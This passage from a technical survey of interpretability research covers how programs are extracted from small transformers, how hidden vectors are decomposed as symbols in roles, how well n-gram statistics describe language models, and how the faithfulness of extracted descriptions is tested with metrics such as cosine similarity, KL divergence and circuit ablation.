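| 3. select | Finds a position whose label matches the current token | The current 3 matches the label on 9 |
| 4. aggregate | Retrieves the token at that position | 9 |
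| 5. project | Raises the logit of the retrieved token | 9 gets a high logit |
| 6. project | Gives the end marker a fixed advantage | The advantage is too small to beat 9 |
| 7. softmax | Makes the prediction | 9 |

The program has a special case at the separator, where it outputs the first number. It outputs the end marker when there is nothing left to copy. Lines 1 to 4 are the induction mechanism that Elhage and colleagues found by hand in their two-layer model. The extraction method found it automatically, and library operations replaced every learned part.

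The program also shows why repeated numbers are a problem. If 3 occurs twice in the list, followed once by 9 and once by 5, line 3 finds two matches and line 4 returns a mixture of 9 and 5. If only pairs of neighbouring numbers are unique in the training lists, the model needs to match two tokens at once. One extracted program does this using a variable with an entry for every possible sequence of three tokens.

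### How often extraction succeeds

Huang and colleagues trained models with one, two or four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens, then tested whether the models generalised to inputs of 51 to 150 tokens. The tasks included 11 algorithmic problems and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. For the formal languages, the model had to list all the tokens that could come next.

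Extraction counts as successful if a program matches the model on at least 90 per cent of random inputs with lengths up to 150. An input counts as a match only if the program and the model make the same prediction at every position scored in training. This is demanding for tasks with long outputs. If a program had an independent 99.9 per cent chance of agreeing with the model on each token, it would match the model on only about 90 per cent of 100-token outputs. The threshold is much easier to reach for tasks with a single output token, such as naming the more common of two symbols.

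| | Tasks where a model generalised to longer inputs | Extraction succeeded | Tasks where no model generalised | Extraction succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic problems | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks on which extraction failed were copying lists with repeated symbols, binary addition, and parity (whether the number of 1s is even). Extraction can also succeed on one model and fail on another trained for the same task. For copying distinct numbers, it succeeded on a two-layer model that was right on 99 per cent of the longest inputs. It failed on a larger, four-layer model that was perfect on the training lengths but got none of the longest inputs right.

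Some of the published programs match their models less closely than the criterion suggests, because the substitution step can lower the match after a model has been counted as a success. The match fell from 94 to 86 per cent for one counting program, and from 92 to 80 per cent for a program that takes three interleaved majority votes. On average, however, substitution did not reduce the match, which was 95 per cent afterwards.

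Training ten models from different random starting points gave similar programs. On the task of finding the most frequent letter, pruning left seven different sets of connections across the ten models, but all ten gave the same program. This is possible because the program doesn't specify which head or layer performs an operation. On the counting task, only one of the ten models generalised, and extraction succeeded for only one.

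### What a failed extraction means

Huang and colleagues suggest that the failures on models that do not generalise occur because those models rely on entangled heuristics that no short program can describe. That may well be true, but the failures could have other causes.

Extraction usually fails at the first step, which replaces layer normalisation with fixed divisors. A model might implement a short algorithm that needs normalisation to work. Extraction failed at this step for five of the formal-language models that generalised perfectly, including the one for brackets nested up to three deep. It succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve. Changing a single number in the depth-four program would make it handle depth three, so a short program for that task exists, but it is unknown whether the depth-three model uses it.

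The criterion also requires the program to reproduce the model's mistakes on long inputs. A model might use a simple method up to 50 tokens and fail unpredictably beyond that, and then no short program would match it at all lengths. Huang and colleagues tested this with six models that were nearly perfect on the training lengths but poor on the longest ones. When the program only had to match on inputs of up to 50 tokens, extraction became possible for three of them. For the other three, replacing normalisation still left almost no matches.

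The best evidence for entanglement comes from pruning the failed models with their original normalisation intact. Most still needed a large share of their connections to reach a 90 per cent match. This makes a short program less likely, but rules out only programs that this pruning method can find.

Across the random restarts, generalisation and successful extraction also did not always occur together. All ten models for copying lists with unique pairs generalised, but extraction succeeded for only seven. For the interleaved majority votes, no model passed 90 per cent accuracy on the longest inputs, yet extraction succeeded for two. A failed extraction therefore suggests, but does not prove, that a model lacks a simple general algorithm.

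### Transformers designed for extraction

Another approach is to change the architecture so that training can only produce something readable. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen trained a modified transformer with ordinary gradient methods and then converted it automatically into a discrete program. In their design, variables take a limited set of values, and each module learns which variables to read and writes its output to a separate slot instead of adding it to a shared stream.

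*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to continuous numbers. The residual stream of its Discrete Transformer is a growing list of single numbers, and each module selects its inputs from that list with a softmax. The softmax's temperature falls during training, much as in Chang and Bergen's masks, until each choice is effectively all or nothing.

Attention heads can only copy a number from one position to another. The MLPs consist of small units that usually take two numbers and return one. Zhang and colleagues turn the trained network into Python code as follows:

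1. For each attention head, test whether it follows one of two patterns: reading from a fixed distance back, or picking the largest or smallest value among recent positions.
2. For each MLP unit, collect its inputs and outputs and use symbolic regression, an automated search for formulas, to find a short expression that fits them.
3. Start from the numbers that matter to the final output and work backwards, replacing each one with its formula until only the input tokens remain.

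One example is a network that computes the parity of the last two bits. A head can fetch the previous bit x, and an MLP unit can combine it with the current bit y. The output should be 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Both x + y − 2xy and (x − y)² give exactly these outputs, but when both inputs are 0.5, the first gives 0.5 and the second gives 0. The regression therefore finds a formula that matches the unit on the inputs the unit received, but may not match it on other inputs.

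Zhang and colleagues report that their method extracts algorithms about as well as an earlier method for recurrent networks on the tasks both can handle. They also found that some heads followed neither pattern, but these heads did not affect the final programs.

The restrictions make extraction much easier, but they exclude methods that an ordinary transformer can use. For example, a head that copies from only one position cannot build the majority program's histogram in one step, because that requires averaging over the whole text. More importantly, a program from either architecture describes a solution that the restricted network learned, not how an ordinary transformer solves the same task.

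### Hidden vectors as symbols in roles

All these programs come from small models. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) study much larger ones but ask the narrower question of how a network's hidden vector stores a structured input, such as a list or a sentence.

Adding up word vectors is not enough, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same sum. McCoy and colleagues instead pair each symbol, or filler, with its role in the structure. They combine the two vectors with an outer product, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. For example, let "cats" be (1, 2), "dogs" (3, 1), the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

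cats chase dogs: [1 3; 2 1]  dogs chase cats: [3 1; 1 2]

where a semicolon separates the rows of each matrix. Multiplying the first matrix by the subject role gives (1, 2), which is "cats", so one can recover the word in each role. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) proposes such sums as a general hypothesis about how networks represent information, and uses it to explain why several interpretability methods work.

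McCoy and colleagues' method, DISCOVER, approximates a hidden vector as

W(Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i) + b,

where f_i is a filler vector, r_i is its role vector and ⊗ is the outer product. The researcher chooses the fillers and roles for each input. Training then finds the vectors, the matrix W and the constant b that minimise the mean squared error.

The researchers also test whether the approximations keep the information the network uses, which a small error alone would not show. They replace the network's own vectors with the approximations, run the rest of the network, and measure the share of test inputs for which the entire output is correct.

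For recurrent networks that reverse lists of letters, the approximation scored at least 99.98 per cent in all ten training runs when each role gave a letter's position from both ends. It did poorly when roles gave only the position from the left. It also did worse when roles were based on a letter's two neighbours, even though there were 729 of those roles and only 21 two-ended ones. Success therefore depends on suitable roles and not just on more parameters.

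McCoy and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees the method will work on a given network. Outer-product sums are very restrictive. With roles that count from the left, for instance, the vectors must satisfy

v(Q M Z) − v(Q S) + v(V S) = v(V M Z).

A good approximation is informative because a network can represent lists in many ways that break this rule. But the approximation does not identify which roles the network uses. If a network used only positions from the left, two-ended positions would fit it equally well, because they include the position from the left.

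They also applied the method to GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three kinds of sentence transformation. At every layer, they replaced the vectors for the part of each prompt that varied. With roles designed for each task, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original model's on all six tasks. Fitting and testing took more than 3,000 GPU hours.

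The approximation also allows precise edits. In the problem −2 + 3 × −4, the researchers subtracted the term for 3 in its role and added the term for 8 in the same role, which should change the model's output from −14 to −34. Such edits worked 98 per cent of the time. The researchers could also move an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90 per cent. These edits provide stronger evidence than replacing whole vectors does, because they show that the model's output depends on individual parts of the structure.

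The researchers left some combinations of filler and role out of the fitting to check that the method had not memorised a separate vector for each one. The approximations still handled these new combinations better than chance on all six GPT-OSS tasks except arithmetic.

DISCOVER describes how a network stores its input but leaves the calculation to the network's own weights, so it does not recover a program. The substitution test can also make the stored information look tidier than it is. In another experiment, a separate decoder reconstructed sentences from the vector at the full stop. It was right 71 per cent of the time with vectors from a middle layer of GPT-OSS and 96 per cent of the time with the approximations of those vectors. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model has a noisy version of the structure and that the approximation removes the noise, which a perfect description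 of the model would have kept.

### Models trained on ordinary text

Huang and colleagues do not expect a short program to describe a whole language model, because the model's training data contains too much varied knowledge and grammar. By their formula, an exact translation of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, would take about 6 × 10³² lines. Pruning in stages avoids writing these out, but it helps only if a small part of the network is enough to reproduce the behaviour. Their method also assumes that the model adds a learned vector for each position, as GPT-2 does, but most modern models encode positions differently.

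A more realistic aim is to find short programs for particular tasks within a language model. Induction heads make this plausible because they occur in real language models and do much the same thing as the copying program. Huang and colleagues leave this for future work. One difficulty is that a language model has no fixed set of inputs for comparing it with such a program, whereas their small models came with an exact task definition.

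DISCOVER works on language models, but only with controlled inputs. The input sentences follow a known grammar, and its best results on GPT-OSS rely on a separate parsing procedure that assigns a role to every token. McCoy and colleagues expect that a broader range of text will require a method that finds the roles itself. An earlier version did this for small recurrent networks.

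## Measuring how much of a model n-gram rules can describe

Even without a program that describes a whole language model, we can measure how often a simple rule makes the same prediction as the model. Nguyen (2024) did this in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* without looking inside the network. The rules are based on counts in the training data, unlike the tables computed from a model's weights.

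### Keep, drop or wildcard

A rule looks at up to seven of the most recent tokens. It keeps each token, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any single token. It then finds every place in the training data where the resulting pattern α occurs, and gives the next token t the probability

R_α(t) = (number of times t follows α) / (number of times any token follows α).

Nguyen modelled the three operations loosely on attention, which can use a token, ignore it, or treat it as interchangeable with others.

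One of Nguyen's example contexts is "the tired dog". Suppose that only three words can come next, and that the counts and the model's probabilities are as follows (all invented):

| | Pattern | Matches | "slept" | "barked" | "ran" | Distance from model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | "the tired dog" | 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Drop "tired" | "the dog" | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
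| Wildcard for "tired" | "the [any token] dog" | 200 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Model | | | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.38 | |

The last column is the variational distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. For the wildcard rule it is (0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02)/2 = 0.05, so 5 per cent of the probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The wildcard rule describes this prediction best and is the only one of the three with the same top word as the model, "barked".

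There are several hundred such rules. Nguyen gives the total as 378, but the totals for shorter contexts (2, 5, 13, 34, 89 and 233) follow a series whose next number is 610. The figure of 378 seems to include only the rules that reach back exactly seven tokens, plus the one that ignores the context.

### How often the rules agree with the model

Nguyen trained the main model, which had 160 million parameters, on TinyStories, a 480-million-token collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The test used 100 unseen stories, or about 22,000 tokens. Nguyen also trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia and tested it on ten unseen sequences of 2,048 tokens each.

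For each token, Nguyen found the rule whose prediction was closest to the model's and checked whether the two had the same top word.

| Rules with up to seven tokens of context | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Closest rule of any kind | 78.9% | 67.7% |
| Closest rule without wildcards | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| Closest rule that keeps only an unbroken run of the latest tokens | 65.2% | 52.7% |
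| Longest run of latest tokens found in the training data | 56.7% | 43.9% |

These figures measure closeness by the largest difference for any single token. With the variational distance instead, the top-row figures fall slightly, to 78.0 and 65.0 per cent.

The models predicted the actual next token 69.6 per cent of the time on TinyStories and 54.9 per cent on Wikipedia. The agreement in the top row is higher than this, so the closest rule must make the same mistake as the model on at least 9 per cent of tokens in TinyStories and 13 per cent in Wikipedia. For example, one story has "Roxy loved to climb", but after "loved to" the model and the closest rule, ". [any token] loved to", both predict "play".

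The rules match the model's full distributions less well than its top words. The average variational distance to the closest rule was 0.27 on TinyStories and 0.39 on Wikipedia.

### The effect of choosing with hindsight

The catch is that Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the model's prediction. Someone who had only the text would not know which of the several hundred rules to use. The 79 and 68 per cent are therefore best read as upper limits on what a method that chose its rule from the text could achieve. (They are not strict limits, since choosing rules for matching top words instead of small distances would give even higher figures.)

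The last two rows of the table use the same rules, so comparing them isolates the effect of hindsight. The last row chooses among the rules by backoff, a fixed procedure that takes the longest run of recent tokens that occurs in the training data. Hindsight adds about nine percentage points on both datasets. It may add more in the upper rows, which have more rules to choose from.

If the best rule is chosen in hindsight, a large enough set of rules can match the model's top word every time. Nguyen gives the example of a set with one rule for each word in the vocabulary, where each rule always predicts its own word. The distance between the rule's prediction and the model's therefore matters too. If the model is evenly split between two words, a rule that is certain of one of them is still 0.5 away.

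On TinyStories, the average distance fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven. However, each larger set of rules contains the smaller ones, so adding rules can never increase the distance to the closest one. In Nguyen's printed examples, some chosen rules match only one or two passages in the training data. A pattern with a single match predicts one token with certainty, like the rules in the trivial set. Matching the model's predictions with rules built from unrelated contexts could show how much of the fit is due to chance.

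Nguyen states that the rules describe the model's predictions but do not explain them. The rules describe a prediction if at least one available rule comes close to it, whereas an explanation would have to give reasons and identify in advance which rule applies. For example, the wildcard rule fits "the tired dog", but an explanation would also have to show why the model treats "tired" as interchangeable with other words here, when it presumably would not do so with "hot" in "the hot dog".

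Backoff chooses its rule in advance, and it agrees with the model on 57 per cent of tokens in TinyStories and 44 per cent in Wikipedia. A better method of choosing could raise these figures, but longer matches alone do not seem to be enough, since backoff did no better on Wikipedia with seven tokens of context than with four.

### Predictions that stay the same across training runs

Nguyen also looked for signs that a rule would fit by training five copies of the 160-million-parameter model that differed only in the order of the training data, and comparing their predictions on about 6,000 seven-token contexts. When the copies agreed, a simple rule that kept only the latest tokens was usually close to their predictions, even if the context was rare in the training data. The result was nearly the same for Wikipedia.

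Unstable predictions cannot have a close rule, because if two copies' predictions are 0.6 apart, no single rule can be less than 0.3 from both. Stable predictions need not have a close rule, but they usually did. How often a context occurred was a less reliable guide than stability. Among contexts that occurred only once, the distance between the model's prediction and the word that had followed in training ranged from almost 0 to almost 1.

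Nguyen suggests treating the predictions that vary between runs as noise and looking for rules, or even explanations, among the stable ones.

### From short rules to long ones

The rules closest to the model change during training. At first, the 160-million-parameter model moved closer to all the rules. Later it moved away from rules with up to four tokens of context, while still approaching those with six or seven. The closest rule also became better at predicting the actual text.

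*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) found a similar order in 1,418 snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models' probabilities correlated most strongly with single-word frequencies early in training, then with two-word patterns, and so on up to five words. The order was the same in Mamba and RWKV models, which are not transformers. This suggests that it comes mainly from the task of predicting text, not from attention.

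A model can also lose short rules by memorising long contexts. Nguyen trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on TinyStories for ten passes, long enough for it to start memorising the stories. Its predictions from only the last few tokens eventually got worse, even on those stories. Nguyen proposes using this decline as a signal to stop training, since it requires no held-out text.

### What transformers can represent

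A transformer could, in principle, contain an entire n-gram model. Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, prove that for every n-gram model there is a transformer that gives every text exactly the same probability. For a model that predicts from the last three tokens, one construction works like this:

1. Three heads in a single layer each attend to a different one of the last three positions.
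2. Each head copies the token it finds there.
3. The output step uses the three tokens to look up a row of next-token probabilities.

The same model can also use one head in each of three layers, with each layer passing tokens one position further along. Svete and Cotterell also give a version with one head in one layer, but it needs a more complicated calculation afterwards. They conclude that no standard check of individual heads can establish whether a transformer has learned an n-gram model.

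The theorem does not show that trained models work this way. The proofs use forms of attention that can ignore a token completely, whereas softmax attention gives every token some weight. Svete and Cotterell conjecture that softmax attention can come close for texts of limited average length. Their construction is also enormous, because its final vector has an entry for every possible context. With three tokens of context, the vector has as many entries as a full trigram table.

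A transformer that reads at most 2,048 tokens is technically a 2,049-gram model, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its table would have more than 10^9,600 rows. Rules limited to a few tokens and based on training counts cannot reproduce everything a transformer does.

Nguyen acknowledges that rules based on training data leave out in-context learning, in which a model uses a pattern from its prompt. Suppose one text contains the made-up words "zib mor" and another contains "zib tal", and both then continue with the same ten words, ending in "zib". Nguyen's rules use at most the last seven tokens, which are identical, so each rule must make the same prediction for both texts. A model with induction heads can predict "mor" in the first and "tal" in the second.

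These predictions may still follow an n-gram rule, but one that counts patterns in the prompt. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) describes a head that attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the last two tokens. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers can represent such a rule for any context length. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) reports that trained models also use approximate matches and combine contexts of different lengths, much as classical n-gram models do to handle rare patterns.

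*Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head* describes a readable model that searches the prompt for exact and approximate matches. This model improved next-token prediction by up to 25 percentage points over other interpretable models. Adding rules that search the prompt in this way to Nguyen's set might therefore describe many of the predictions that can't be described using counts from the training data.

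### Agreement with text is a different measure

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed the limit on context length. Its predictor finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the text that also occurs in a corpus, and predicts the next token from the counts of what followed that run. It uses a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the corpus, to count a phrase of any length across 1.4 trillion tokens in about 20 milliseconds.

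On human-written text from The Pile, the predictor gave the actual next token a probability above one half for 47 per cent of tokens. A 5-gram model did so for 29 per cent. When the longest match had only one continuation in the corpus, that continuation was correct 75 per cent of the time.

The 47 per cent is not comparable with Nguyen's 79 per cent, because Liu and colleagues measured agreement with what people wrote, while Nguyen's figure measures agreement with a model and benefits from hindsight. Liu and colleagues also tested model-generated text. Agreement was similar to that for human text, and slightly higher for larger models when they always chose their most likely token.

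An n-gram predictor can predict text well without being a good description of a model, because the counts also contain information that models do not use. On the human-written tokens to which Llama-2 models gave the lowest probability, infini-gram was still right more than 20 per cent of the time. Mixing its predictions with those of GPT-J lowered GPT-J's perplexity on the test set from 6.51 to 5.85, even though the counts came from The Pile, the corpus GPT-J was trained on.

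The search tool also helps test claims about memorisation. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses it, along with other checks, to argue that models that follow the rules of invented languages are not copying answers from their training data.

### Measurements on larger models

Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with counts from their training data, The Pile. For each context, Izzo counted what followed that exact sequence, without choosing among rules. This works only for contexts that occur in the training data, so the results do not cover new text.

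The match was almost perfect for 20 per cent of the sample, with a variational distance of at most 0.0056. The sample deliberately included many contexts of different lengths and frequencies, so the 20 per cent figure does not apply to ordinary text. Many of the best matches were templates, such as the line that introduces an answer on a question-and-answer site.

The worst matches were mostly contexts that occurred only once or twice. When a context occurs once, the counts give its single continuation a probability of 1, which the model does not reproduce. Counts this small are a poor guide to what usually comes next, so the mismatch is not a failure of the model.

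More surprisingly, the models also did poorly on some contexts that occurred over 10,000 times. These were mainly contexts with many possible continuations, such as code just before a variable name. Among frequent contexts, the rank correlation between the uncertainty in the counts and the distance from the 12-billion-parameter model was 0.81.

Izzo also tested whether the gap between the models and the counts came from the models' limited vector size, which prevents the logits from varying independently. A freely fitted approximation with vectors of 2,560 entries came much closer to the counts than any of the models did, so vector size does not explain most of the gap.

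Larger models can look more or less like n-gram models depending on the rules:

| Study | Compared with | Largest model | Change with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | Closest rule with up to seven tokens | 1.4 billion | Almost none |
| Izzo | Exact counts for contexts seen in training | 12 billion | Generally closer |
| Michaelov and colleagues | One- to five-word patterns, on unseen sentences | 12 billion | Further from the shortest patterns |

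*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) also reports a decline for short patterns. The correlation with 5-gram scores from Wikipedia fell from 0.57 for the smallest Pythia model tested to 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion parameters. These results are compatible if larger models depend less on the last few words and learn more from long contexts.

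Among studies that don't choose a rule for each token, Michaelov and colleagues provide the best evidence that simple statistics still matter in larger models. For each training snapshot, they predicted the model's log-probabilities from word frequency, 5-gram probability and how similar in meaning a word was to its context, using one set of weights for all words. These three measures explained 86 to 98 per cent of the variance at their early peak, and at least half after the first steps of training. Similarity in meaning is not an n-gram statistic, however, so n-grams alone would explain somewhat less.

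Better n-gram models can also narrow the gap. In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) trained models that combine neighbouring tokens step by step in a tree. On TinyStories, these models matched the best available estimates up to a length of about eight tokens, then fell behind deep transformers. They are far more accurate than counting at longer lengths, but they contain learned matrices and MLPs, so they are not tables that a person can read.

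How well n-grams describe a model also depends on the task. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) reports that models' probabilities follow corpus statistics more closely on tasks that require knowledge than on tasks that require reasoning. Nguyen doubts that rules over individual tokens could describe how a model writes a rhyming poem about mathematics, and suggests that rules over categories of words might do better. The feature rules extracted from attention heads are a step toward such rules, but they come from the weights and do not yet describe a whole prediction.

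## Testing whether an extracted description is faithful

An n-gram rule can predict the same word as a model without showing how the model arrived at it. A faithful description has to match what the network computes, not only some of its outputs. Researchers have five main tests for this, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. Compare the description's logits with the network's.
2. Compare the top words or the probabilities.
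3. Repeat the comparison on kinds of input that played no part in building the description.
4. Change something inside the network and see whether the output changes as the description predicts.
5. Use the description to prove a minimum accuracy for the network.

The order is rough. A careless experiment inside the network can mislead more than a careful comparison of probabilities.

### Similar logits

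Chen and colleagues use cosine similarity to measure how well their lenses match a model. This is the dot product of two logit vectors divided by the product of their lengths. They rejected the plain difference between the vectors because it depends heavily on the input and on the scale of the model's activations. The cosines, averaged over 100 sentences, mostly lie between 0.85 and 1, which they take as a sign that the expansions capture most of the model's behaviour on many inputs.

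For the eight-token phrase "new simple neural architecture, the Transformer", they also print the top words of the model and of the joint lens at every position. Counting the matches gives a different picture:

| Model | Order | Cosine similarity | Matching top words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 1.000 | 5 of 8 |
| GPT-2 | 1 | 1.000 | 1 of 8 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0 | 0.980 | 4 of 8 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1 | 0.994 | 6 of 8 |
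| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0 | 0.977 | 2 of 8 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 1 | 0.993 | 8 of 8 |

On one phrase, the first-order expansion of GPT-2 has a cosine of 1.000 but gets only one word right. At the end of the phrase, GPT-2 predicts "is" and the expansion predicts "Neural". A cosine of 1.000 therefore doesn't guarantee that the expansion predicts the same word as GPT-2, though one phrase isn't enough to tell how often they differ.

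For example, suppose the network gives three tokens logits of −100, −101 and −102, and the description gives them −102, −101 and −100. The cosine between the two lists is 30,601/30,605, or about 0.9999. But the network's probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 per cent, and the description's are 9, 24 and 67 per cent. Subtracting the mean from each list of logits leaves (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1), whose cosine is −1.

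Adding the same offset to every logit changes cosine similarity but leaves the softmax output unchanged. If two lists of logits have the same offset and the same spread around it, and the offset is r times the spread, their cosine similarity is about r²/(r² + 1) even when their variations around the offset are unrelated. That is 0.990 for r = 10 and rounds to 1.000 for r = 45. A large shared offset in GPT-2's logits would explain the second row of the table, although Chen and colleagues don't report the offsets.

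Cosine similarity also ignores the scale of the logits, which affects the softmax probabilities. Logits of (3, 2, 1) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) have a cosine similarity of exactly 1, but softmax gives the first token 67 per cent of the probability in the first case and 37 per cent in the second.

Subtracting the mean from each logit vector corrects only for a constant offset. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and logits with a standard deviation of 3, raising a single logit by 10 multiplies that token's odds by about 22,000, but the cosine similarity between the original and changed vectors is still 0.9999. The score barely changes because it averages over tens of thousands of tokens that the model would never produce, although the prediction depends on only a few tokens.

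The offset may even affect the expansion, because the optimised jet weights minimise the sum of squared differences between the logits. Over 50,000 tokens, an error of 1 in the shared offset adds as much to this sum as an error of 224 in one token's logit, so the optimisation may make the ranking less accurate to get the offset right. Subtracting the average output vector from every token's output vector before optimising removes the offset without changing any probability.

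### Matching words and probabilities

Top-1 agreement checks whether the description and the model have the same most likely next word, but it ignores confidence and can count a near-tie as an error. Suppose a model gives three words probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. A description that gives them 34, 33 and 33 per cent agrees on the top word, while one that gives them 45, 46 and 9 per cent does not, even though its probabilities are closer to the model's.

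The usual way to compare whole distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i),

where p is the model's distribution and q is the description's. It is zero if the two are identical. In this example, it is 0.26 for the first description and 0.11 for the second, so it ranks them correctly. For the reversed logits with the cosine of 0.9999, it is 1.15. For the toy network's direct path, it is only 0.03.

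KL divergence becomes infinite if the description gives zero probability to a word that has nonzero probability under the model. Tables of raw corpus counts routinely do this. Smoothing the counts avoids the problem, as does using variational distance, which Nguyen used.

These scores mean little if the description is computed from something that already contains the model's answer. GPT-Neo's eight matches out of eight are weak evidence because a first-order lens uses the model's final state, which determines its output. A score also needs a baseline. If word frequencies alone agree with a model on 30 per cent of tokens, a table that agrees on 35 per cent adds little.

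### New kinds of input

A description can match the model on familiar inputs even if it describes the wrong mechanism, because several mechanisms would give the same answers there. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) constructs such cases and measures how badly the description fails on unfamiliar inputs.

They trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets of 20 types, up to ten levels deep. The models had to choose the right closing bracket for an opening bracket at least ten positions back. To do this, the head in the second layer attends to the most recent unmatched bracket. The researchers simplified its queries and keys with a singular value decomposition, keeping only the few directions in which these vectors varied most over 1,000 training sequences.

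With four directions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100 per cent of the time on bracket patterns that had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often gave a different answer. Even with eight directions, the simplified model did poorly on some cases that the original handled well at nesting depths of 11 and 12, which were deeper than those in training.

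Friedman and colleagues suggest that the strongest directions mostly record coarse facts, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even. That is enough for easy cases. The finer distinctions that the model needs for new patterns account for little of the variation, so the simplification drops them.

A simplification that used no data also failed, so the training data used to find the directions can't be the only cause of such failures. This simplification gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position. It matched the original network on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. A researcher relying on it would have overestimated the network's accuracy on deeper nesting.

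Similar gaps appeared in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. For words that had already occurred in the function, simplifying one head, which seemed to be an induction head, left 75 per cent of predictions unchanged in Java but as few as 61 per cent in other languages. More deeply nested Java code caused no noticeable gap, so changing the input does not always expose a bad description.

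Whole programs extracted from small transformers had to match their models on inputs up to three times as long as the training inputs. A bigram table needs a different test. It already has a row for every token, so the test is whether each row holds across the many kinds of text in which its token can appear. If the table lists "least" as a token that "at" promotes, one can check whether this also holds when "at" follows "pay", and when it appears in a recipe, in computer code or in a list of addresses.

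### Changing the inside of the network

Ablation can, at least in principle, distinguish a model's own mechanism from another that gives the same answers, which tests of outputs alone cannot do. Researchers can remove the part of the model that the description covers and see whether the behaviour disappears, or remove everything else and see whether it survives.

The second version is the standard test for circuits. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tried it on the best-studied circuit in GPT-2, which completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The usual score compares the logits of the right name and the wrong one:

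score = 100 × (circuit's logit difference) / (full model's logit difference).

The circuit's discoverers had reported a faithfulness score of 87 per cent. Miller and colleagues found that reasonable changes to the procedure could move the score above 100 per cent or below zero. Removing individual connections instead of whole components raised the score. Resampling, which replaces activations with values from another text, gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Ablating at every token position also lowered the score.

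The faithfulness score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 2/2.25, or 89 per cent. Dividing first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average to 138. Scores for individual prompts also varied enormously, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore match the model well on average but badly on many individual prompts.

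Different replacement values remove different information, so the choice can change which connections seem necessary. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that reports what share of the characters so far are x's. The program uses one connection only for the tokens' positions. Resampling leaves these positions intact because they are the same in every text, so the connection seems unnecessary, but setting it to zero removes the positions and makes it seem essential. Three automated search methods had appeared to miss part of the correct circuit, but all three found it perfectly when both the search and the answer key used resampling.

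Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found the same disagreement in a trained language model, Qwen3-0.6B. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased and new questions. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with values from other capital questions changed nothing, because the activations hardly differ between questions. The neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the answer depends on, and there is no evidence that they carry information about particular cities.

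This matters for n-gram tables, because an order-0 jet path is itself a circuit with everything else set to zero.

Choosing a circuit by its ablation score can also give the wrong one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size. Among circuits from four automated search methods, the one with the lower KL divergence from the model behaved worse on new prompts in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, even with resampling.

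Zeros did much worse than resampling in a separate test, which compared edited versions of known circuits. On a task where GPT-2 has to complete a range of years with a later year, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 4.4 per cent of pairs with resampling and 53.4 per cent with zeros, which is close to chance. The circuits wrongly ranked higher with zeros were on average 25.5 percentage points less accurate than the alternatives.

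Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the unnatural inputs that the remaining components receive. When they restored selected signals from the intact model, 96 of 100 wrong preferences reversed. They selected these 100 cases, so the proportion does not apply to all errors. Their measure of behaviour also uses resampling, which gives resampling an advantage over zeros. The comparison shows that the two methods often disagree, but it is weaker evidence about which is right.

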